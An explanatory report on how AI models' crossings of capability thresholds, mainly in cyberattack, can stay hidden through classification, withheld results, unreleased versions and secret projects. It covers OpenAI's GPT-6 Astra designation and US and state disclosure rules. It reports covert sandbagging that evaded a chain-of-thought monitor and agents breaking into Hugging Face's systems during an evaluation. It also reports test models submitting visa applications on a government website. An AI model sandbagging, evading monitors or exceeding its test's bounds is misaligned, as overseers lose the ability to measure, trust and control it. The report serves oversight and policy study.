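# Hidden crossings of AI capability thresholds: classified projects, detection and disclosure

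## Capability thresholds, classification and three ways a crossing stays unknown

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, for example in cyberattack or weapons design, at which an AI developer or a government says that extra safeguards or decisions are due. A model crosses the threshold when it reaches that level. Outsiders usually learn of a crossing from the developer's announcement, but a crossing can also stay hidden from AI safety researchers. A company may have kept the test result to itself, a state may have classified it, or nobody may know because nobody has run the right test.

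### Who sets a threshold, and what follows from it

A developer can set thresholds for its own models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, first published its thresholds in December 2023. They cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to do AI research), with two levels called High and Critical. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company deploys a High model only after safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it, because a model can do damage inside the company during a test or in internal deployment (use by the company's own staff and systems). A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards to require, and the company's leadership decides.

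Governments can set thresholds too, as President Trump directed US agencies to do for cyber capability in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026.

A threshold is a form of words, and people have to apply it. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, which the company restated in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026):

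- It can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them ("zero-day exploits"), at all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for cyberattack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

"Hardened" means that defenders have added protections. No number stands behind "many".

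### How tests decide, and why they give a lower bound

In an evaluation, testers set a model tasks under fixed conditions and score the results to find out what it can do or tends to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents the evidence for GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

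Part of that evidence came from automated benchmarks. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and scores how far each attack gets. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI distrusted the figure because the flaws may have been in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

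The rest came from long experiments that experts supervised. OpenAI's staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating-system kernel, some standard tools and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised only for safety and to validate results, and were not allowed to contribute ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the released product's protections, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra produced a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours.

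An outside security firm, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Different targets and different amounts of effort could explain why these results were more mixed. Irregular's evidence alone would have made a weak case for Critical. The designation was a judgement that seems to have rested mostly on OpenAI's own long experiments.

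A test gives a lower bound on a model's ability, because the best score from the methods testers tried cannot be higher than the best score from all possible methods, including those nobody has thought of. OpenAI warns in the system card that other prompts, further training, longer runs or different surrounding software could bring out more than its testers saw. For example, a tester who had stopped the browser experiment after one day would have recorded a failure.

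Refusals can also hide ability. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions and a warning line at 80%. Astra scored 63.33% on its answers as given and 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, so whether it crossed the line depends on how refusals are counted. The higher score may overstate its ability, since a model can refuse a question it could not have answered.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to evade detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought (the working text a model produces before it answers) caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch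 covert sandbagging. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment is evidence that it can sandbag covertly, but not that it would do so without being told to.

Scores can also overstate a model's ability, as the flaw recalled from memory shows. But once testers have guarded against that, a finding that a model has crossed a threshold is more reliable than a finding that it has not. A working exploit proves that the model could build it, but a failed attempt may be due to either the model's limits or the testers' methods.

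### One crossing in public: Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI disclosed the Astra crossing in stages, and different people learned different things at each.

In early August 2026, only OpenAI had the results. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. The next day it told a news outlet first, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports, and then published its own statement. OpenAI told the public the model's name and the level in question, and said it had paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, but it gave no scores. It also said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model, so a few outsiders stood to learn more than the public.

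"Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence. Astra had performed well enough on early tests that OpenAI could no longer justify treating it as below the capability threshold, so the company tightened its controls without waiting for proof that the model had crossed it.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. It also discussed a separate event, the Hugging Face incident of July, which did not involve Astra. During a cyber evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

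OpenAI made the designation on 1 September. It briefed reporters that day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. Readers first saw the evidence then: the perfect ExploitBench score, the attacks on the browser and the operating system, and the two unreported flaws. They had to wait for the system card for fuller detail on safety and alignment testing.

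OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get access "in the coming days". Only a small group of trusted testers had the strongest cyber functions. OpenAI published the system card the same day, with methods, scores and outside testers' findings. Its shorter *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

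The designation came 25 days after the first warning, and the full evidence followed two days later, though some of it remains unpublished. The system card summarises a longer internal report on safeguards, which OpenAI is withholding because parts of it could help attackers. The company has also not named the browser or the operating system, since their users may still be exposed. Nothing in the record shows how long Astra had the ability before anyone at OpenAI measured it.

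### The researchers who depend on these documents

"The alignment research community" is a loose term for people who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and how to keep control of systems that do not. They work at AI developers, universities, non-profits and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

When safety researchers learn of a crossing depends on where they work. A safety researcher inside OpenAI could have known by 6 August. AISI and the non-profit SecureBio tested Astra before its release, though AISI had limited time and could not finish testing how well monitors catch Astra when it works as an agent. Everyone else relied on the press and what OpenAI published. The wider community works from threshold frameworks, system cards, benchmark papers, incident reports and government orders.

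Developers write their own system cards and can revise them. On 9 September OpenAI expanded the Astra card's discussion of the limitations of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. On 22 September it corrected a set of health scores after finding a misconfigured test. OpenAI's claims in the original card were somewhat more confident.

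### State secrecy and company secrecy

Classification is the system by which a government restricts information by law. Its purpose, in the words of the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, is to make it less likely that people or foreign nations gain unauthorised access to "government-held information" and use it to harm national security. The rules for the United States stand in Executive Order 13526, which ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* (2009) reproduces in full. (ISOO is the Information Security Oversight Office, which has a supervisory role in the system.)

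Under the order, an authorised official may classify information if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, if it falls into a listed category, and if the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could be expected to cause. The level depends on the expected damage: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The listed categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, so they easily cover a government test of a model's skill at cyberattack.

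A person with a security clearance can see classified information at that level only if they have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that their official duties require the information. Whoever holds the information must check that need. An AI safety specialist with a Top Secret clearance at one agency may therefore know nothing about a test at another.

A special access program is a US classified program with stricter access limits than its classification level alone requires. The government does not acknowledge that some of these programs exist. Their funding can also be hidden in the black budget, which is government spending whose purpose, and sometimes amount, is classified.

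Trade secrecy protects a company's test results as property, through staff contracts and limits on access, and managers can release the results whenever they like. OpenAI went from an internal conclusion to a public statement in a day. An official who holds a classified score has no such freedom, even after a leak. Under the order, information stays classified after an unauthorised disclosure, whereas a trade secret loses its protection once it becomes public.

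In other respects the state is more constrained than a company. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, whereas a company may keep a poor test result quiet for either of the last two reasons. Classified information also has a release date, by default ten years after the decision and in most cases no more than 25, while a trade secret can last as long as the company guards it. The release date is little help here, because a test result would be out of date long before then. Between February and September 2026, OpenAI went from one model treated as High in cybersecurity to another designated Critical.

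The two kinds of secrecy overlap when a company works for the government. The government can classify results that the company produces under contract, and the company is then no longer free to publish them.

### Secret results, unreported versions and secret projects

A crossing can stay unknown in three ways, which call for different kinds of search.

In a secret result, a publicly known model crosses a threshold, but the test, threshold or score is classified or withheld. For example, the US National Security Agency (NSA) might run its classified cyber benchmark on a commercial chatbot and find that it scores above the threshold. Millions of people could be using the chatbot without being able to look up its score. Even the developer "may or may not be informed", according to Breaking Defense's (2026) account of the June 2026 order.

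An unreported version is a hidden model from a known developer that differs from the one publicly tested, such as an internal model or a military version. The Hugging Face incident involved one. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack along with a second OpenAI model, which the company had neither released nor publicly named. OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week after it happened, and has since deactivated the second model. The incident does not establish whether that model had crossed any threshold, and outsiders cannot look up its tests because it has no public name.

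A difference between versions of a model is not in itself a sign of concealment. For example, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" Astra, a test variant that does not hold back on risky requests the way the public model does, and published several of its scores beside those of the ordinary model.

A secret project is an AI development effort whose existence or scale is concealed. One example would be a defence ministry training its own model in a data centre that outsiders don't know about. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was secret in the same way until August 1945. Outsiders have no model to try, developer to question or system card to read, so they must look for the resources a large project uses, such as chips, electricity, money and people.

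### What is known about secret training by governments

The hardest possibility to rule out is that a government has secretly trained a frontier-scale model, meaning one trained with computing power comparable to that used for the leading public models. The documents described so far do not show whether any government has done so.

US law lets officials classify an AI project, and special access programs and the black budget could hide its staff and funding. The US government also takes a strong interest in what frontier models can do. But the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the published text of Executive Order 14409, covers government access to models that private developers build and contains no provision on models that the government trains itself.

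The US government's arrangement to borrow private models is some evidence against a secret American project, since a government that borrows models may have none as good of its own. The evidence is weak, because the officials who run the access scheme might have no need to know about a separate program, and a government with its own model would still want to measure everyone else's. The order provides no evidence about what China or any other state has done.

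The argument on the other side is that a powerful model would be valuable to a military or an intelligence service, some governments could pay for one, and they have kept large projects secret before. Each point is plausible, but the existence of a secret project is still conjecture, because none of these points is an observation of one. A military version of a commercial model wouldn't show that such a project exists either, because adapting an existing model takes far fewer resources than training one from the start. It belongs with the unreported versions.

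The lack of a public announcement is weak evidence either way, since a secret project would not announce itself. Finding no physical or human traces would be better evidence against such a project, if people had searched in places where a project of that size could hardly avoid leaving them.

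## Tracing who is told when a model crosses a threshold

A test result can stop at any of several offices between the tester and the public. Outsiders cannot see a secret result, but many of the rules on who receives such results are public, so outsiders can use them to narrow down who could know.

The United States has a written route of this kind for one capability, cyberattack, in Executive Order 14409.

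### The route under Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave three officials 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process, a standard way of measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack. The officials were the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the Director of the NSA), and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the Director of CISA, the agency that defends civilian government networks). They had to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian body in the Commerce Department. The order does not mention NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was already testing frontier models for the government.

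The same officials had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no number or description for that threshold, so readers cannot tell how it compares with OpenAI's Critical level.

The NSA Director makes the final decision, but the order is not entirely clear about what that decision covers. It tells officials to "determine the threshold" and adds that "such a determination" belongs to the Director, after consultation with the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the Director of CISA and others. Read literally, this means that the NSA Director sets the threshold. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy non-profit, interprets the order to mean that the Director both sets the standard and judges whether each model meets it. This interpretation is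 probably right, because the order doesn't assign the judging of models to anyone else.

The order covers disclosure in a single clause, which directs officials to share assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The clause sets no deadline, names no one to decide what is appropriate, and does not mention the public. A safety researcher might count as one of the "researchers" but could not insist on receiving an assessment, because the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

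Developers take part voluntarily. Under the framework that the order calls for, a company can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early and whom the company can help choose. That release may come well before the public one. If a company uses a model only internally, there is no release to set the 30-day period. The company could still ask for a determination, but the order would not require it to.

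The designation itself is not voluntary. The NSA can test any model it can get hold of, including every model on public sale, and "there's no opting-out", as Breaking Defense put it. A company that stays out of the framework therefore keeps only its unreleased models from the NSA, and it may be less likely to hear how its released models scored.

Section 3 ends with a clause stating that the section does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The clause limits only that section, and the government has used other powers to hold models back. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress dated 9 July, says the administration required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency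 we need*, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A suspension is hard to hide from customers, and it lets outsiders infer that officials found something alarming even if the test results stay secret.

According to the briefing for Congress, the arrangement could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The order's benchmark also measures only cyber capability. Section 3 has no provision for measuring whether a model has crossed a threshold for biological weapons, or for passing on the result.

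### CAISI stops publishing

Until June 2026, CAISI was the main US government body that both tested frontier models and published its findings. About a week after Trump signed the order, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal reported this in an article reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI went on testing models and working with other agencies, but its results now stay inside the government.

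The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. It quotes a statement in which a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and neither confirmed nor denied the halt. Later events support the report. In August, members of Congress began asking why the assessments had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. Officials had described the halt as lasting only while agencies implemented the order, but it continued for at least three months after the order's main deadline.

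One product has come out since. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with CAISI, with results for roughly 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as a measure of how much a model helps with questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses. The best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly. The release is weak evidence that CAISI can publish its own assessments again, because a private company published the test and the scores.

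The loss matters because CAISI could check a developer's claims from outside the company. Its British counterpart, AISI, now does more of this publicly. In July, Transformer noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. An American reader could learn more about American models from a British agency's findings than from their own government's. Disclosure through these cards depends on the developer's consent, since the developer writes the card and AISI has no direct regulatory powers.

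CAISI was already weak before the halt. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment. In May a notice of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. The Journal's sources said the White House ordered the removal. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to heed CAISI. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write its role into law.

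### The framework that officials finished and kept back

The officials met the order's deadline of 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House briefed companies the next day.

It is unclear how much the leading companies knew before that briefing. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see the details. The Croatian outlet tportal, relaying Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Both accounts can be true if the final text differed from the draft or if the companies had seen only parts of it. Companies that the White House did not brief would have to decide whether to join a scheme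 they had not read.

tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* quotes a White House official as saying that the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. The framework's criteria for covered models and its method for measuring cyber capability would go only to the developers and researchers who needed them. An outsider therefore cannot assume that everything withheld about the framework is a state secret, since some of it may be ordinary paperwork that officials prefer not to release.

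That difference matters legally because the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, exempts properly classified material. An agency that withholds an unclassified record needs a different exemption, and the requester can challenge its choice in court. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that by 3 September opponents had sued federal agencies over how little they had disclosed about their testing of frontier models. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

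Outsiders also have no list of participants. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that in late August the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's role in the programme without naming the companies in it. Without such a list, outsiders who hear nothing about a model can't tell whether the NSA tested it and found it below the threshold, tested it and found it above, or never had access to it.

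### The national security memorandum of June 2026

Three days after the executive order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which concerns the government's own use of AI and increases the number of officials who work with powerful models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs the national security agencies to work with industry so that the most advanced frontier models become "broadly available to national security professionals". The agencies must ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable and operate lawfully.

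To meet that condition, agencies have to test the models, and those tests could produce secret results separate from the NSA benchmark, including on capabilities that the benchmark leaves out. An intelligence agency might also discover that a commercial model is unusually good at some dangerous task by using it at work. If that work is classified, the discovery probably will be too. The government also has contracts for running models on classified networks, and the model in use there may not be the same one that the public tests covered.

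The memorandum also directs the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center to help industry protect data centres and advanced AI. This help can include joint testing, research and development, in which government and company staff would work under the same secrecy. Like the executive order, though, the memorandum mainly concerns access to models that industry builds.

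A section on AI threats names security officials but again leaves out CAISI, according to the Journal's report. Together with the publication halt, this suggests the administration was moving the job of judging dangerous capabilities towards agencies that rarely publish. Some officials quoted anonymously in the report saw the halt as a contest for influence between Cairncross's camp and CAISI's supporters. Both explanations could be true, and either would leave the public with fewer results.

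### What changed between October and December

In October 2026 the White House began to demand a different kind of disclosure, reports of incidents involving AI models. Anthropic had told the government that, among other incidents, one of its models had submitted visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website during testing, one in May and 19 in August. On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body that Trump had just set up to oversee AI policy, said companies must report such incidents immediately. They told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*) that the process was "not optional", but their statement did not specify any penalty.

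Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, told the State Department on 8 October and published a report the next day. The public therefore learned of the May application about five months after it happened, but only about two weeks after the company found out. Most of the delay was in detection, so a duty to report immediately would have shortened it by only about two weeks.

The demand covers incidents, but a model can cross a threshold without one. If a model builds a working exploit inside a sealed test and nothing escapes, a company could comply fully with the October statement and tell nobody. An incident can also reveal an ability that no test had measured, as outsiders saw when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

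Meanwhile CAISI, which the administration had renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was moving closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials there. On 8 November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported, based on two anonymous former officials, that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI still had no permanent director and was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

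Critics of the new arrangement told the Associated Press that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry. Others thought that being nearer the President could bring the unit attention and money. Nobody in the AP report claims that a finding has been altered. But informal reporting leaves fewer records than a formal transfer would, so investigators would have less evidence if someone did suppress a finding.

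The disclosure on 2 December followed a different route, as AI companies told the government, which then gave the public a general warning. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that the companies had told them of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". They added that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

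Around the same time, Anthropic published a set of theoretical papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. One contains an algorithm that would solve some of the underlying problems faster than known methods for very large keys, but it is far slower than existing attacks at the key sizes people use. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) includes Anthropic's statement that it found the results with unreleased Claude models and shared drafts with outside cryptographers before publishing. The papers may or may not be among the discoveries the agencies meant. They don't establish that any model crossed a threshold, but they showed outsiders some of what an unreleased model could do before they had a system card for it.

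### The argument over a classified benchmark

There is good reason to classify at least part of the NSA's benchmark. If a foreign intelligence service obtained the tests, it could work out which exploits the US government can and cannot detect. Hickok (2026) grants this point in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, although she criticizes the order. Some test cases might also contain unpatched flaws in real software, and publishing those would reveal them to criminals.

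Secrecy also keeps a test useful, because the questions stay out of training data. Scale AI gave this as its reason for withholding the DualChem data.

Both arguments apply most strongly to the test questions, less to the scores, and least to the fact that a model has crossed the threshold. Scale AI withheld its questions but still reported how models performed, and OpenAI announced Astra's designation without naming the software the model had attacked. An adversary who learns that a model is a "covered frontier model" gains a reason to steal or misuse it, but will often have that reason already from the developer's own publications. The case for hiding a score is strongest when the score would expose the NSA's methods, for example if a model excelled at a single technique that the agency had thought only it knew.

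Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, objects mainly that outsiders cannot check the NSA's judgement. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. She argues that freedom-of-information requests will not uncover the criteria or the results, so academics, journalists and smaller AI companies could not find out what the threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where agencies publish at least some criteria and keep records that courts or independent experts can later review. She adds that even inside a participating company, developers without security clearances may never learn their own model's score.

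This last possibility could do direct harm. The engineers who train and monitor a model are best placed to add safeguards, but if only a few cleared colleagues learn the score, the engineers may carry on as if the model were less capable than it is. Officials could prevent this by sharing assessments with developers, which the order allows but does not require.

The proposal from the Federation of American Scientists assumes classification is necessary and focuses on the risk of error. If the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, no outside expert can catch a mistake. Under the proposal, federally funded research and development centres would assess models, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. These centres are non-profit organisations that do technical work for government under long-term agreements. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory,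 Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The proposal would also have NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, since the order has none.

These centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience with the agencies involved, though the proposal acknowledges that another assessor would add time and cost. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They would be less independent of the government, because they work under contracts with the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. A centre might hesitate to tell its main customer that the customer had set the threshold in the wrong place.

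This reform would do more to improve the hidden result than to reveal it to outsiders. More experts would know, and they might catch a wrongly scored model, but they would be bound by the same secrecy. Meeting Hickok's objections would also require publishing some unclassified information. The two proposals are easy to combine. Outside assessors could check the classified work while the government published a short statement of which models it had tested and which it had designated.

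### Laws that compel a report

Companies have reporting duties under other laws, although none of those laws was written around the NSA's threshold.

**European Union.** The EU's AI Act covers companies that place general-purpose AI models on the European market. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. The notification usefully alerts the Commission to a large model, but doesn't show whether the model has crossed any particular capability threshold.

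The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company does the work. A system built only for an intelligence service is therefore exempt, but a commercial chatbot that an army also uses is still covered for its civilian uses. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a company that keeps a model in-house could argue that it has few or no obligations to the Commission.

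**California.** The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to the problem because it covers internal use. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they set and assess capability thresholds. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell the office about.

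A state official could learn of an unreported version from the internal-use summaries, but the public could not, because SB 53 exempts the summaries from the state's public-records law. The summaries are also three months apart. Astra went from first warning to designation in less than a month, so a model could cross a threshold and go into heavy internal use well before the next summary was due.

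SB 53 lets companies redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A redaction on national security grounds is therefore a modest clue, because readers learn that something is missing and an investigator could later ask for the original. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risk from lawful federal government activity, which matters for military work.

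New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, so the deadline does not apply if there is no incident. California allows 15 days for most critical incidents and 24 hours where there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Like every state law on frontier AI, Illinois' SB 315 can regulate companies but cannot order a federal agency to hand over a classified score. Nor can it release a company's cleared staff from their federal duty of secrecy. Congress could also narrow what states can do. According to Transformer, the discussion draft of a broader federal AI bill lost the support of most Democrats because it contained a clause overriding state laws.

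Suppose a Californian company trains a very large model and uses it only in-house. The NSA tests the model with the company's permission and finds that it exceeds the classified threshold. The executive order does not require the NSA to tell the company. If the NSA does tell a few cleared employees, they are not allowed to pass the score to the state. If the company had made its own assessment of the risks from internal use, it would still have to send California a summary, which could reveal the danger without mentioning the NSA. The public would hear nothing until the company deployed the model or something went wrong. If the government had built the model itself, the duties that apply to companies would not apply.

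The table sets out the main routes, leaving aside leaks and voluntary announcements.

| Result | Who receives it | Deadline | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA cyber score or "covered frontier model" designation | NSA and the officials it consults; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | None for sharing | None required |
| CAISSI model assessment | Government agencies; feedback to the developer | None | Halted in June 2026 |
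| Incident under the October 2026 White House demand | Government and affected organisations | Immediately | Expected, with no stated penalty |
| EU notice of a model above 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Two weeks | List of models |
| California risk summary for a newly deployed model | Public | On or before deployment | Yes, with redactions |
| California risk summary for internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Three months, or another schedule the company sets | No |
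| California critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Individual reports exempt from records requests |
| New York safety incident, from 2027 | State government | 72 hours | No immediate publication required |

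## Checking whether published tests cover the model in use

A published test result applies to the system the testers ran. The system in use may have the same name but differ because someone has trained the model further, given it other tools or relaxed its refusals. An outsider who finds a reassuring score in a system card therefore has to work out whether the score covers the model they are worried about.

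*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines an AI system as a model plus the components around it, such as its prompts and the databases it can search. The model consists of its architecture and its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The surrounding components strongly influence what the system can do, so two systems with identical weights can get different scores on the same test.

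### Comparing a system card with a running system

The comparison covers five things. Fine-tuning, in the first row of the table, is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller dataset.

| Compare | In the system card, look for | About the system in use, ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Version name, test dates, variants tested | Version name, last update, any fine-tuned copies |
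| Training data | The date when the data ends | Any data added since |
| Tools | Software, files and helper agents in each test | Software it can run, data it can search, permissions it holds |
| Refusals | How testers counted refusals, any "helpful-only" scores | Filters around the model, settings the customer can change |
| Computation per task | Time limits, number of attempts, agents working in parallel | The same limits in daily use |

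Each answer will be "same", "different" or "unknown". An "unknown" is easy to mistake for a match, especially when the two systems share a name.

A difference in weights can change every score in the card. Anyone who has the model's files can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the files does, and compare it with the developer's. Most outsiders can only send the model questions, so they have to trust the version name or rerun the card's tests. Matching scores are weak evidence that two versions are the same, since different versions can do equally well on one test and differ on another. Astra, for example, solved more than twice as many of Irregular's security challenges as its predecessor, so the older model's results would have badly understated its abilities. A fine-tuned copy should usually differ from its original by less than that.

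Knowing what data a model was trained on helps to predict where its abilities will differ from those of the tested version. A model with extra training on satellite images may get better at reading them without getting any better at cyberattack. Its published cyber score could then still be accurate even though its image scores were out of date. New data can also raise a score without raising ability, which is why OpenAI distrusted Astra's perfect result on flaws that the model might have seen in training. A database that the model can search should be counted as one of its tools rather than as training data, because reading a document doesn't change the model's weights.

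A model that can only write text might describe a likely flaw in a program, while one with tools to run code can test for the flaw, read the error message and try again. Astra built its browser exploit with tools and helper agents, so that result does not directly apply to a model used in an ordinary chat window.

Missing tools can also make a government version less useful than the public one. A US official told Vincent that they could do as much work in 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home as in four hours on government systems (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The official blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, where they could not connect the model to other software, build agents or use it inside their inbox. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and the models may have differed as well as the tools.

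Refusals can hide ability that another version of a model would show. On OpenAI's 60-question biology test, Astra answered 38 questions correctly. OpenAI's higher figure of 90% comes from counting another 16 refusals as correct. A version with the same knowledge that never refused should score between 38 and 54. OpenAI's warning line is 48, so the published figures don't show whether such a version would score above or below it. Where a developer publishes scores for a helpful-only variant, they are a better guide, because they come from testing a version that does not refuse.

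More computation per task gives a model longer to work, as Astra's browser exploit required, or more attempts. For repeated attempts, simple probability gives the size of the effect. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would have about a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts. The real gain is often smaller, because attempts tend to fail for the same reason. The user also has to recognise the success, which is easy for an exploit that either works or doesn't and harder for a research idea.

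If a card reports that the tested version crossed a threshold, a version with the same weights, at least as many tools, at least as much computation and no stricter refusals has almost certainly crossed it too. If the tested version fell short, a version that differs in any way that could raise its ability may still have crossed the threshold. Both conclusions are less certain when the weights have changed, because fine-tuning can damage one skill while improving another.

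### Classified versions of commercial models

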